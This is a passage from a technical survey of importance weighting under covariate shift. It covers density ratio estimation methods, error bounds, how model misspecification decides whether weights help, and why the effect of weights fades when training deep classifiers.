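Sugiyama and colleagues report that KLIEP tended to beat the other methods in simulations. The training and test inputs were Gaussians that differed only by a shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate, so log w was linear in the inputs. They gave logistic regression Gaussian basis functions as features, so the comparison doesn't show how well logistic regression would have done with the inputs themselves as features.

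### How errors in the weights affect the model

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, asked how much a fitted model changes when estimated weights replace exact ones on the same training set. They first rescale both sets of weights to sum to 1, so an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor has no effect. They then call a learning algorithm distributionally β-stable if changing the weights from W to W′ changes the loss of the fitted model, on every possible example, by at most β times the distance between W and W′. Averaging over deployment examples gives

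|R_P(h_W) − R_P(h_W′)| ≤ β · d(W, W′).

Their theorem gives β for kernel methods that minimise the weighted loss plus a penalty λ‖h‖², where ‖h‖ measures how complex the function h is. Suppose that the loss is convex, that it changes by at most L times any change in the prediction, and that the kernel is Gaussian. If the distance is Σ|W_i − W′_i|, then β is at most L²/(2λ). The proof has three steps:

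- Each model minimises its own objective, and the penalty makes the objective curve upwards. Comparing the two minima shows that 2λ‖h − h′‖² is at most L · d(W, W′) times the largest difference between the two models' predictions.
- That largest difference is at most ‖h − h′‖, so ‖h − h′‖ is at most L · d(W, W′)/(2λ).
- The loss on any example changes by at most L‖h − h′‖, which gives the bound.

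In the A/B example, suppose again that the developer thinks 8% of training inputs are of type B when the true share is 10%. Type B then gets 56.1% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the distance is 0.122. Deleting 61 of 1,000 equally weighted examples would change the weights by the same distance. With L = 1, the deployment risk changes by at most 0.061 if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.01 the bound is 6.1, which is too large to be useful. A strong penalty reduces the effect of bad weights by making the model less responsive to all the data.

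Estimated weights are sometimes better than exact ones, and the theorem doesn't show that exact weights give a good model. Suppose the developer knows that deployment is half A and half B, and estimates the training shares from the sample. If a sample of 1,000 happens to contain 108 B inputs instead of the expected 100, each gets a weight of 4.63 instead of 5, which cancels the surplus. For the model that errs on 4% of A inputs and 30% of B inputs, this method reduces the standard error of the estimated deployment error from 2.7 to 2.3 percentage points. It works because there are only two frequencies to estimate, with plenty of data for each.

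### Samples that do not overlap

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, illustrate the opposite situation with two Gaussians in the plane. Both have standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, with deployment centred at (0, 0) and training at (3, 3). The true weight satisfies

log w(x) = 9 − 3(x_1 + x_2),

which logistic regression can represent exactly. Yet the classifier they trained gave noticeably inaccurate log weights.

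Multiplying the right-hand side by any positive constant a leaves the classifier's boundary at the line x_1 + x_2 = 3. If this line separates the two samples perfectly, a larger a always gives a lower log loss, because the classifier is more confident and never wrong. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, and classifying the samples perfectly does not determine the ratio.

Stopping the fit at some large a gives weights of w^a, which exaggerate the differences between the true weights, the reverse of Shimodaira's flattening. If two training inputs have true weights of 0.01 and 0.001, the ratio between their weights grows from 10 to 100,000 at a = 5, so a single example can end up with nearly all the weight.

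Only inputs on the wrong side of the boundary can determine the value of a. Choi and colleagues analyse one-dimensional Gaussians with means μ and −μ, where the true slope of log w is 2μ. They show that the number of samples needed grows exponentially in μ². On average, one input in 740 crosses the midpoint when μ is 3, one in 32,000 when μ is 4, and one in 3.5 million when μ is 5.

In the two-dimensional example, 1.7% of inputs cross the line. With 20 inputs in each sample, the line separates the two samples about half the time, but with several hundred it almost never does. A flexible classifier can still separate them with a curved boundary. A large enough neural network can separate any two finite samples of distinct points, even when P and Q are the same, and would then give every training input a weight near zero. Perfect accuracy on the data used for fitting therefore isn't evidence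 that the distributions are far apart.

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose training an invertible neural network, called a normalizing flow, on the pooled inputs and estimating the ratio from its outputs. An invertible map stretches or compresses p and q by the same factor at each point, so the ratio is unchanged. In their example, the flow squeezed both samples into a single Gaussian ball and the estimates improved. Bringing the samples closer together can't fully explain the improvement, because dividing every coordinate by 10 also does that and leaves unpenalised logistic regression with exactly the same problem. Choi and colleagues leave a theoretical account of the improvement to future work.

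The ratio is unchanged, so d2 is still exp(18), or about 66 million. Better estimates of the weights would not make the weighted average less variable.

### Bridging distributions

Another approach is to divide a large shift into small ones. For any intermediate distributions with densities r_1, …, r_k,

p/q = (p/r_1) · (r_1/r_2) ⋯ (r_k/q).

Rhodes and colleagues used this identity in telescoping density-ratio estimation. *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (Kimura and Bondell, 2024) describes this method as creating intermediate samples by blending inputs from the two original samples in gradually changing proportions. The method then estimates each ratio separately and multiplies the results.

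Three evenly spaced Gaussians between (0, 0) and (3, 3) would create four steps of 1.06 standard deviations each. The best classifier for neighbouring samples errs on 30% of inputs, compared with 1.7% for the original pair, so the data determine each slope well. But the errors in the four estimated log ratios add up, so if each is too high by 0.2, the final weight is too high by a factor of 2.2. Each classifier must also extrapolate, because the weight of an input near (0, 0) includes the ratio between two distributions centred far from it.

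Kimura and Bondell show that mixtures of p and q are only one of many possible paths between them. Another path consists of densities proportional to p^λ q^(1−λ), the same intermediate distributions that flattened weights produce. Sampling along such a path requires the unknown ratio, so their algorithm alternates between estimating the ratio and updating the samples. They report better estimates than with ordinary mixtures, but more steps helped little. In one experiment, going from 10 to 100 steps reduced the mean absolute error only from 35.4 to 34.1, with a standard deviation of 2 to 4 over ten trials.

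### Weights without an upper limit

Unbounded weights are harder to estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −log x. The weight is therefore also −log x, which grows without limit near 0, even though d2 is only 2. Standard kernel methods can't represent this weight, because they produce only bounded functions.

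The 2026 paper estimates the weight indirectly in three steps. It first estimates the relative density ratio of Yamada and colleagues, here called φ, which never exceeds 1/α. It then caps the estimate slightly below 1/α, and finally converts it back with

w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ).

The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors in large weights. With α = 0.5, a weight of 100 corresponds to φ = 1.980. If the estimate of φ is 1.990 instead, the converted weight is about 200.

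This magnification slows convergence. Let N be the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and let ι, which is at least 1/2, measure how smooth φ is. The error in φ shrinks as N^(−ι/(2ι+1)), the best possible rate. If the weights have a finite moment of order k, the error bound for w shrinks as

N^(−(ι/(2ι+1)) · (1 − 4/k)).

With ι = 1/2, the rate for φ is N^(−1/4), and the rate for weights with eight finite moments is N^(−1/8). The bound for w shrinks only if k exceeds 4, so a finite d2 is not enough. In the example above, every moment is finite, so the rate can come arbitrarily close to the one for φ.

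The paper also shows when kernel regression achieves the same rate with estimated weights as with known ones. If all moments are finite, guaranteeing a near-optimal rate for every smoothness of the regression function that the theory covers requires N to grow at least as fast as n^(1 + 1/(2ι)), where n is the number of labelled examples and N is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. This is n² for ι = 1/2 and n^1.5 for ι = 1. Ignoring constants, which the theorem does not specify, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution in the first case and about 32,000 in the second.

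### Nearest neighbours instead of a ratio

In *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) choose weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the weighted training inputs and the deployment inputs, without modelling the ratio. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it remains informative when the two samples have no points in common.

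Nothing limits the weight of a training input, so the optimal plan sends each deployment input's share, 1/m, to the nearest training input. A training input's weight is then n times the fraction of deployment inputs for which it is the nearest training input. Estimating the deployment risk with these weights is the same as giving each deployment input the loss of its nearest training example, a long-established method of filling in missing data.

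Lang and colleagues claim that, under their conditions, the estimate has the same large-sample variance as an average over m labelled deployment examples. In some cases this variance would be lower than the usual theoretical limit for such problems, and they call this super-efficiency.

A simple case contradicts the claim. Suppose training and deployment inputs are both uniform between 0 and 1, with m = n, and the labels are fair coin flips coded as +1 and −1. This case satisfies their conditions, so the claim implies that the estimated mean label has a variance of 1/n. But a weighted average of n independent labels has that variance only if all the weights are equal. Here they are very unequal, because about 44% of training inputs are not the nearest neighbor of any deployment input and get zero weight. The actual variance is about 2.5/n, and it would still be 1.5/n with unlimited deployment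 inputs. The excess variance would be hard to see in their first simulation, because random noise accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in its labels.

The method needs much more training data as input variables are added, as does the nearest-neighbour rule in Ben-David's slides. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which part of the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) with d input variables.

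### Weighting in fewer features

If most variables are irrelevant to the label, a developer can map each input x to a few features u = R(x) and weight on those. The new weight is an average of the old ones. To see this, add up the deployment probability of all inputs with the same features:

p_R(u) = Σ w(x) q(x) = q_R(u) · E_Q[w(x) | u],

where the sum runs over every x with R(x) = u. Dividing by q_R(u) gives w_R(u) = E_Q[w(x) | u]. Averaging within groups removes the variation inside each group, so

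E_Q[w²] = E_Q[w_R²] + E_Q[Var(w | u)].

The last term can't be negative, so the second moment can't increase. This is the order-2 case of the data processing inequality.

But the reduced inputs may no longer satisfy covariate shift, as when a developer leaves out age in the blood pressure example. Suppose all patients have the same blood pressure, 80% are old in training and 20% in deployment, and the disease affects 10% of old patients and 40% of young ones. With age included, the weights are 0.25 and 4, and d2 is 3.25. Without age, every weight is 1 and d2 is 1, its lowest possible value. But the disease rate at that blood pressure is 16% in training and 34% in deployment, so a model fitted with the new weights will predict 16% when the deployment rate is 34%.

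*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes this mismatch in its error bound as the average difference between the two label probabilities, which is 18 percentage points here. The mismatch disappears if the features are sufficient, meaning that the label does not depend on x once u is known. The paper proves that features sufficient in training are also sufficient in deployment if covariate shift holds for the original inputs and the weights lie between two positive constants. A developer can therefore look for a violation of sufficiency in the labelled training data by checking whether age still predicts disease once blood pressure is known.

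Their method learns features from one part of the labelled data, estimates the weights with a classifier on those features, and then fits a weighted predictor on another part. If the features are sufficient and the log weights have smoothness β, the error from estimating the weights shrinks as m^(−β/(2β+d)), where d is now the number of features and m is the sample size for that step. With the original p variables, p replaces d in the exponent. For β = 2, halving this part of the bound takes about 23 times as much data with 5 features, but more than 10^15 times as much with 100 original variables.

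Weighting on features helps even when the weights are known. In one model that Jiao and colleagues solve exactly, training inputs are uniform and each irrelevant coordinate has a weight of 1 + τ(2x − 1), where τ sets the size of its shift. If all coordinates are used for weighting, each irrelevant one multiplies the main term of the excess risk by 1 + τ²/3, the second moment of its weight. Ten such coordinates with τ = 0.9 make that term about 11 times as large.

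They also compared four versions of the method on six data sets. The table gives the percentage of deployment examples each version classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | Learned features, weights from features | Learned features, weights from original inputs | Learned features, no weights | Original inputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
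| Moon | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weights from features did best on every data set, while weights from the original inputs did better than no weighting on only three. Except on Circle, most of the improvement over the last column came from learning features, not from weighting. The experiments used flattened weights, with an exponent set separately for each data set, so they don't test the exact weights the theory covers.

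The advantage did not carry over to pretrained networks. Office-Caltech contains images of ten kinds of object from four sources, and Jiao and colleagues trained on three sources and tested on the fourth. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, their method reached 85.9%, 76.9%, 83.4% and 100% on the four sources. Ordinary training without adaptation, also from a pretrained network, reached 95.8%, 87.5%, 100% and 91.5%. The theory also may not apply to these images, since nothing establishes that the four sources differ only by covariate shift.

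## When reweighting is needed and when it is not

If a model class contains the true relation between inputs and labels, the unweighted fit can recover it from any sufficiently varied set of training inputs, and even accurate weights mostly add variance. Otherwise, the weighted and unweighted fits generally converge to different models, and the weighted one is better in deployment.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

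Suppose the correct label for an input x is x² and the model is a straight line. In training, 90% of inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and 10% are uniform between 1 and 2. In deployment, all inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. The weight is 0 for inputs below 1 and 10 for inputs above 1, and d2 is 10. The table shows the least-squares results with unlimited data.

| Fit | Fitted model | Squared error in training | Squared error in deployment |
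|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line | 1.62x − 0.44 | 0.063 | 0.285 |
| Weighted line | 3x − 2.17 | 1.21 | 0.0056 |
| Line plus an x² term, weighted or not | x² | 0 | 0 |

Each line fits its own distribution best but fits the other poorly. Weighting reduces the deployment error by a factor of about 50, but it does so by ignoring nine tenths of the data. If the labels also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 3, sampling error adds about 180/n to the deployment error of the weighted line and 55/n to that of the unweighted line. The two lines then have equal deployment error at about 450 training examples. With fewer examples, the unweighted line is more accurate, even though it does not converge to the best line for deployment.

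With an x² term, the model can represent the true curve, so both fits converge to it and differ only in their sensitivity to noise. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the deployment error is about 30/n with weights and 10.7/n without. The inputs below 1 were misleading when the model was a line, but now they help determine the curve's coefficients.

A developer can use this difference to check the model. If the model is correct, the weighted and unweighted coefficients differ only by sampling error. The slopes of 1.62 and 3 would still differ however much data the developer collected, which is evidence that a linear model is wrong. The check can't detect an error in a region that has no training examples.

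### Why a correct model needs no weights

Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give a short derivation. Let the model assign the probability p_θ(y|x) to each label, and let θ* be the true parameter. Under the log loss, using θ instead of θ* at an input x raises the expected loss by

KL(p_θ*(·|x) || p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0.

This holds separately at every input, so θ* minimises the average loss under Q, under P, and under any set of non-negative weights. Feng and Tian add that the training risk must curve upwards around θ*. If it were flat in some direction, we could not use the training data to distinguish θ* from other parameters in that direction.

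Shimodaira had already compared the variances in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and found that when the model is correct, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods in large samples. He did not settle what happens in finite samples, or whether another kind of method could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) answered both questions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

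Their result uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*. It contains the second derivatives of the loss at θ*, averaged over inputs and their labels. Let I_S be this matrix for training inputs and I_T the same matrix for deployment inputs. The error of maximum likelihood follows in three steps:

- In large samples, the estimate θ̂ has a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n, so parameters that strongly affect the training loss have small errors.
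- An error of θ̂ − θ* raises the deployment risk by about ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I_T (θ̂ − θ*).
- Averaging this over training samples gives an excess risk of about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n), where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Without any shift, I_T equals I_S and Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) is d, the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues prove that, once n passes a threshold, the excess risk is at most of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, for large enough n, every method has an excess risk of at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some true parameter near any given one. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than that factor. The constants 1/2 and 1/50 differ by a factor of 25, so a better method could exist. Shimodaira's result shows that weighted likelihood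 is not better, at least in large samples.

### Extrapolation with a correct model

In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, I_S and I_T are the averages of xxᵀ over training and deployment inputs. Suppose the d training coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Deployment shifts their means by δ_1, …, δ_d and changes their standard deviation to s. For a model without an intercept, Ge and colleagues calculate

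Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = δ_1² + … + δ_d² + s²d.

The excess squared error is about this number divided by n, because squared error is twice the log loss here. The trace can be moderate when d2 is enormous:

| Change from training to deployment | d2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| One input, mean shifted by 2 standard deviations | 54.6 | 5 |
| 100 inputs, each mean shifted by 0.5 standard deviations | 7 × 10^10 | 125 |
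| One input, standard deviation 10 times as large | infinite | 100 |

In the last row, halving the error of a weighted average would take about 10^30 times as much data. A correct linear model would need only twice as much, because its excess error is 100/n, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples. Most deployment inputs lie farther out than almost any training input, but the model has only one slope to learn. That slope is off by about 1/√n, so the prediction at an input of typical size 10 is off by about 10/√n, and squaring this gives the excess error of 100/n.

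Weighting would lose this advantage. For the weighted fit, Ge and colleagues replace the trace by Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹), where G_w is the average under Q of w² times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, and H_w is the average curvature of the loss in deployment. When the model is correct, the new trace is never smaller than Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹). It is 186 instead of 5 for the first row of the table, so weighting requires about 37 times as much data there, and it is infinite for the last row.

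The unweighted guarantee holds only when n is above a threshold, which in the linear model grows from order d for small mean shifts to order d³ for very large ones. The trace also includes input shifts that are irrelevant to the labels. In a logistic regression example, Ge and colleagues shift the inputs by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the labels. The error still grows in proportion to d + r², because maximum likelihood still has to estimate that direction's effect from the data.

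### Wrong parametric models

Ge and colleagues also show that in some misspecified problems, maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters while its weighted version converges to the best ones for deployment. The straight line fitted to x² is one example. If no weight exceeds a fixed limit, the excess risk of the weighted fit is at most of order Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹)/n, again up to a logarithmic factor. Excess risk is now measured against the best model in the class, since none is correct.

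Their evidence that weighting is optimal for wrong models is weaker than their lower bound for correct models, which applies to every pair of input distributions and every model class that meets their conditions. For wrong models, they construct one combination of distributions and model classes in which no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor. Weighting is therefore guaranteed to be consistent when the weights are bounded, but there is no general guarantee that it is efficient. The break-even point of 450 examples shows that a wrong model is not enough reason to use weights when data are scarce and noisy.

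### Kernel regression with a correct class

Many flexible methods have no fixed list of parameters. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is again the complexity of the function. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analysed this method for a true function f* that belongs to the kernel's class. If no weight exceeds M, the unweighted fit has, with high probability, a squared deployment error of at most

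4λM‖f*‖² + 80σ²M (log n / n) Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + λM).

Here σ² is the noise variance and μ_1, μ_2, … are the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall quickly if the class consists of very smooth functions. The first term is the bias from the penalty, and the second is the effect of noise.

A covariate shift changes the best penalty λ. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/j², the best λ is proportional to M^(−1/3), and the error is proportional to (M log n / n)^(2/3). For M = 8, the best penalty is half as large as without a shift, and the error is four times as large. A weaker penalty lets the function fit more closely the few training examples in the regions that matter most in deployment.

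Ma and colleagues prove that for every M there is a pair of distributions for which no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Tuned unweighted ridge regression is therefore nearly optimal in the worst case. Fitting it does not require the weights, but the best λ depends on their upper limit. Ordinary cross-validation tends to choose too large a λ because it selects the best penalty for the training distribution. A developer who instead tunes λ by weighted cross-validation uses importance weights to choose the model, though not to fit it.

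The choice between a penalty and a constraint also matters. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training error, while constrained least squares minimises the training error among functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. Without a shift, both methods achieve the best rate. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues construct problems in which the constrained method has an error of at least order M³/n², even though f* satisfies the constraint. If M grows in proportion to n^(2/3), that error stays above a positive constant, while the error of ridge regression shrinks roughly as n^(−2/9).

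A true constraint can make predictions worse in deployment because the fit satisfies it in whatever way adds least to the training loss. Suppose again that types A and B make up 90% and 10% of training and half each of deployment. The right predictions are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the developer knows that three times the right prediction for A plus the right prediction for B cannot exceed 3. If the training labels average 1.1 for A and 0 for B, unconstrained least squares predicts exactly those averages, while constrained least squares predicts 1.05 and −0.15. Measured against the right predictions, the constraint halves the mean squared error in training, from 0.009 to 0.0045, but raises it in deployment from 0.005 to 0.0125. This happens because the constraint makes the prediction for B worse, and B makes up only 10% of training but half of deployment.

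The proven disadvantage of constrained least squares applies only to severe shifts. M³/n² exceeds the ridge rate only when M is above roughly n^(4/7), and the theorem covers M only up to order n^(2/3). For 10,000 examples, this means M between about 190 and 460, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If the weights are unbounded but d2 is finite, the argument for the unweighted fit does not apply, because it requires every deployment region to have at least 1/M of its probability in training. For this case, Ma and colleagues proved that weights truncated at √(n · d2) are nearly optimal. For a kernel class with D free coefficients, the resulting error is of order σ² d2 D/n up to logarithmic factors, with d2 in place of M. Ma and colleagues do not prove that the unweighted fit fails on these problems.

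### Kernel regression with a wrong class

Gogolashvili and colleagues studied flexible model classes that do not contain the truth. Let v be any weight function that averages 1 under Q, so that v(x)q(x) is a density. Under their conditions, kernel ridge regression with weights v converges to what they call a projection, the function in the class closest to the truth under that density. This projection is the best function in the class for deployment when v = w and for training when v = 1.

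Their error bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as n grows. The second is the distance, measured over deployment inputs, between the projection for v and the projection for w, and more data cannot reduce it. In the example with x², the squared distance between the two lines is 0.28, which accounts for nearly all of the unweighted line's deployment error. If the class contains the truth, both projections equal the truth and the distance is zero, so the developer can choose v purely to reduce variance. Equal weights are then a reasonable choice.

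Some flexible classes can still be wrong in this sense. Gogolashvili and colleagues list polynomial kernels, kernels built from a fixed number of random features, additive kernels, and the kernels that approximate neural networks of finite width. Universal kernels, such as the Gaussian, can approximate any function with a finite mean square as closely as desired. But if the true function lies outside a universal class, no function in the class is closest to it, because a more complex one can always come closer. The convergence theorems therefore do not apply.

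Their simulations suggest that weights can still help there. The true function was exp(−1/x^(2k)). Training inputs had mean 0 and variance 0.5, and deployment inputs had mean 1.5 and variance 0.3, which makes d2 about 27. With a Gaussian kernel and k = 1, the unweighted fit was slightly more accurate than the weighted one when each used its best λ. The weighted fit was more accurate with k = 25, where the function is close to 0 between −1 and 1 and jumps almost to 1 outside that range.

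Neither function is strictly in the Gaussian kernel's class, because that class contains only analytic functions and exp(−1/x^(2k)) is not analytic at 0. But a function of moderate complexity can approximate the smooth curve well and cannot do the same for the jump. With a finite sample, a model can therefore be effectively wrong even if its class can approximate anything, because the penalty keeps the fit away from functions that would be accurate enough.

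### Do large models make weights unnecessary?

Ge and colleagues say that their assumption of a correct model suits modern machine learning, because large models are expressive enough to be approximately correct. Gogolashvili and colleagues similarly suggest that extra parameters bring a misspecified problem closer to a well-specified one, which would explain why large models seem more robust to covariate shift. As an argument against weighting, this has three premises:

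- A large model class contains a function close to the truth.
- The results for classes that contain the truth also hold for classes that nearly contain it.
- The training inputs determine that function well enough for the deployment inputs.

The claim about expressiveness is plausible for the class as a whole, but training selects from the class under a penalty, limited steps or limited data, and the functions it can reach may all be poor approximations. In the simulation with k = 25, for example, the kernel class can approximate anything, yet weights improved the fit.

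Unweighted least squares can fail when the function class is only nearly correct, even with unlimited data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some function in the class is within ε of the true function at every input, so its squared error is at most ε² under any input distribution. They show that unweighted least squares can still select a function whose deployment error is almost M ε², where M is the largest weight.

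For example, suppose all deployment inputs come from a region with 1% of the training inputs, so that M is 100. One function is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.0025 in both training and deployment. A second function is exactly right outside the region and off by slightly less than 0.5 inside it. Its training error is slightly less than 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so least squares selects it, even though its deployment error is almost 0.25. With correct weights, least squares would select the first function. A nearly correct class therefore makes weights unnecessary only if M ε² is small or the class contains no function that concentrates its errors in this way.

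Amortila and colleagues also found a method that avoids the amplification without knowing anything about the deployment distribution except that the weights are bounded. It compares each candidate f with every rival g, but only on the training inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ:

minimise over f the maximum over g of (1/n) Σ 1{|f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ τ} · [(f(x_i) − y_i)² − (g(x_i) − y_i)²].

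In the example, the two functions differ by only 0.05 outside the region, which is less than τ = 3ε = 0.15, so the method ignores those inputs. Inside the region the first function is much more accurate, so the method selects it. In general, with unlimited data, the selected function is within 4ε of the truth at almost every input, which limits the squared error here to 0.04. This bound requires the class to contain a function that is nearly correct at every input. If the class is only nearly correct on average over the training inputs, no method that selects a function from it can avoid the amplification in the worst case, because the class might contain only the second function.

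Even an exactly correct model class is of little use if the training inputs do not determine the right function. Ge and colleagues acknowledge assuming a positive definite Fisher information, which means every direction in parameter space affects the training loss. Suppose a linear model has two inputs with standard deviation 1 that are independent in deployment but have correlation ρ in training. The trace is then 2/(1 − ρ²), which is 2.7 for ρ = 0.5 and about 100 for ρ = 0.99. If ρ is 1, the trace is infinite, because the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. The agents trained on CoinRun had a similar problem when the coin was always at the end of the level.

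Enlarging the model makes this problem worse. Suppose the true function is again x², the noise variance is 1, and deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, but the developer adds higher powers of x to the model. Every model in the table can represent the true function, and the unweighted fit's deployment error is about the number in the table divided by n.

| Highest power in the model | All training inputs below 1 | 10% of training inputs above 1 |
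|---|---|---|
| x² | 255 | 10.7 |
| x³ | 5,900 | at most 40 |
| x⁴ | 152,000 | at most 50 |
| x⁵ | 4.2 million | at most 60 |

When all the training inputs are below 1, the weights do not exist, yet the quadratic model extrapolates fairly well, with an error of about 0.03 from 10,000 examples. The model with powers up to x⁵ is also correctly specified, but its error is still about 4 with a million examples, when the labels lie between 1 and 4. Larger classes are more likely to contain the true function, but they also contain more functions that agree with it on the training inputs and differ from it elsewhere. The last column shows how much a little coverage helps. When no weight exceeds 10, the trace is at most 10 times the number of coefficients.

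The optimality theorem of Ge and colleagues does not cover models with more parameters than training examples, because it requires n to exceed a threshold that grows with d. It therefore excludes many of the large models that they give as its motivation.

Weights may not help a large model, because they cannot distinguish between functions that agree on every training input. They can also make no difference where coverage is good. If a model fits separate values for type A and type B, each value is the average label for its type, and the weight cancels out of that average. The deployment error is then 5.6σ²/n with or without weights, compared with 2σ²/n for the same number of labelled deployment examples. Without further assumptions, the only way to reduce this error is to collect more labels, preferably for type B.

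For a linear model with constant noise, the trace depends only on the inputs, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled deployment data before relying on an extrapolation. A value far above the number of coefficients means that predictions in deployment depend on directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. A low value means that the coefficients are precise enough for deployment if the model is correct, but the developer cannot check that from the inputs alone.

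## Reweighting in neural networks and language models

Weights change a fitted model by making some errors count more than others. A neural network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every training label, with or without weights, which leaves no errors to weight. Whether weighted and ordinary training then give the same predictions on new inputs depends on the loss, the length of training and any penalty on the parameters.

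### Why the weights fade

Classification networks usually minimise the log loss. For examples that the network classifies correctly and with confidence, this is almost the same as the exponential loss exp(−m), where the margin m is the network's output times the correct label, coded as +1 or −1. Multiplying this loss by a weight gives

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)),

so a weight of w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the example's margin. For a weight of 256 this is 5.5, which matters a great deal when the margin is 2 and hardly at all when it is 100. Margins also keep growing. Once every example is on the right side, doubling all the outputs doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and training never settles.

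The effect is easy to calculate for a model f(x) = ax + b with two training examples. One is at x = 1 with label +1 and weight 256, and the other is at x = −1 with label −1 and weight 1. If gradient descent starts from a = b = 0 and takes very small steps, the two margins are log(1 + 512t) and log(1 + 2t), where t is the number of steps times their size.

| Training time t | Margin of the heavy example | Margin of the light example | Decision boundary |
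|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1 | 14.5 | −0.16 |
| 10^12 | 33.9 | 28.3 | −0.09 |

Without weights, the boundary stays at 0. Weighting moves it towards the lower-weight example, but the gap between the margins never exceeds 5.5, while the margins grow without limit. The boundary therefore returns to the midpoint, though extremely slowly.

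*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers when a flat boundary can separate the training data. For any weights between two positive limits, gradient descent on the exponential loss converges to the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. The remaining difference from that boundary shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't change which boundary is farthest from the data. A weight of zero deletes the point and can move the boundary, so the theorem excludes it. If no flat boundary separates the data, the weights keep some influence, because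 the classifier must get some examples wrong and the weights affect which ones.

The result is weaker for nonlinear networks. Xu and colleagues show that, as the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the smallest margin, rescaled for the size of the parameters, approaches its maximum under any importance weights. This doesn't prove that networks trained with different importance weights make the same predictions, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still disagree elsewhere.

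The shift can still do harm when the effect of the weights fades during training. Xu and colleagues also bound the deployment error by the weighted share of training examples with a margin below some γ, plus a term proportional to √(d2/n)/γ and a smaller remainder. When a network separates its training data, the first term is zero for a small enough γ, but the factor √d2 remains whether or not training used weights.

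### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

The theory followed an experimental finding. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and ran each with nine random seeds for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

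Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs depended strongly on the importance weights. By the end there was no clear relationship. All the networks trained without regularisation had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on a test image 82% of the time on average, and networks trained with the same importance weights but different seeds agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is a little high for this comparison because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine seeds before comparing weightings, which removes much of the randomness between runs. Even so, changing the relative weight by a factor of 65,536 had no visible lasting effect.

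One possible explanation is that cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so a good classifier has no reason to favour either class. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

Byrd and Lipton also removed part of one class from the training set and reduced the weight of the other class to compensate. Removing the examples clearly shifted the predictions, but the weights did not rebalance them. They therefore suggest sub-sampling, which works like rejection sampling, as an alternative when the training set is large.

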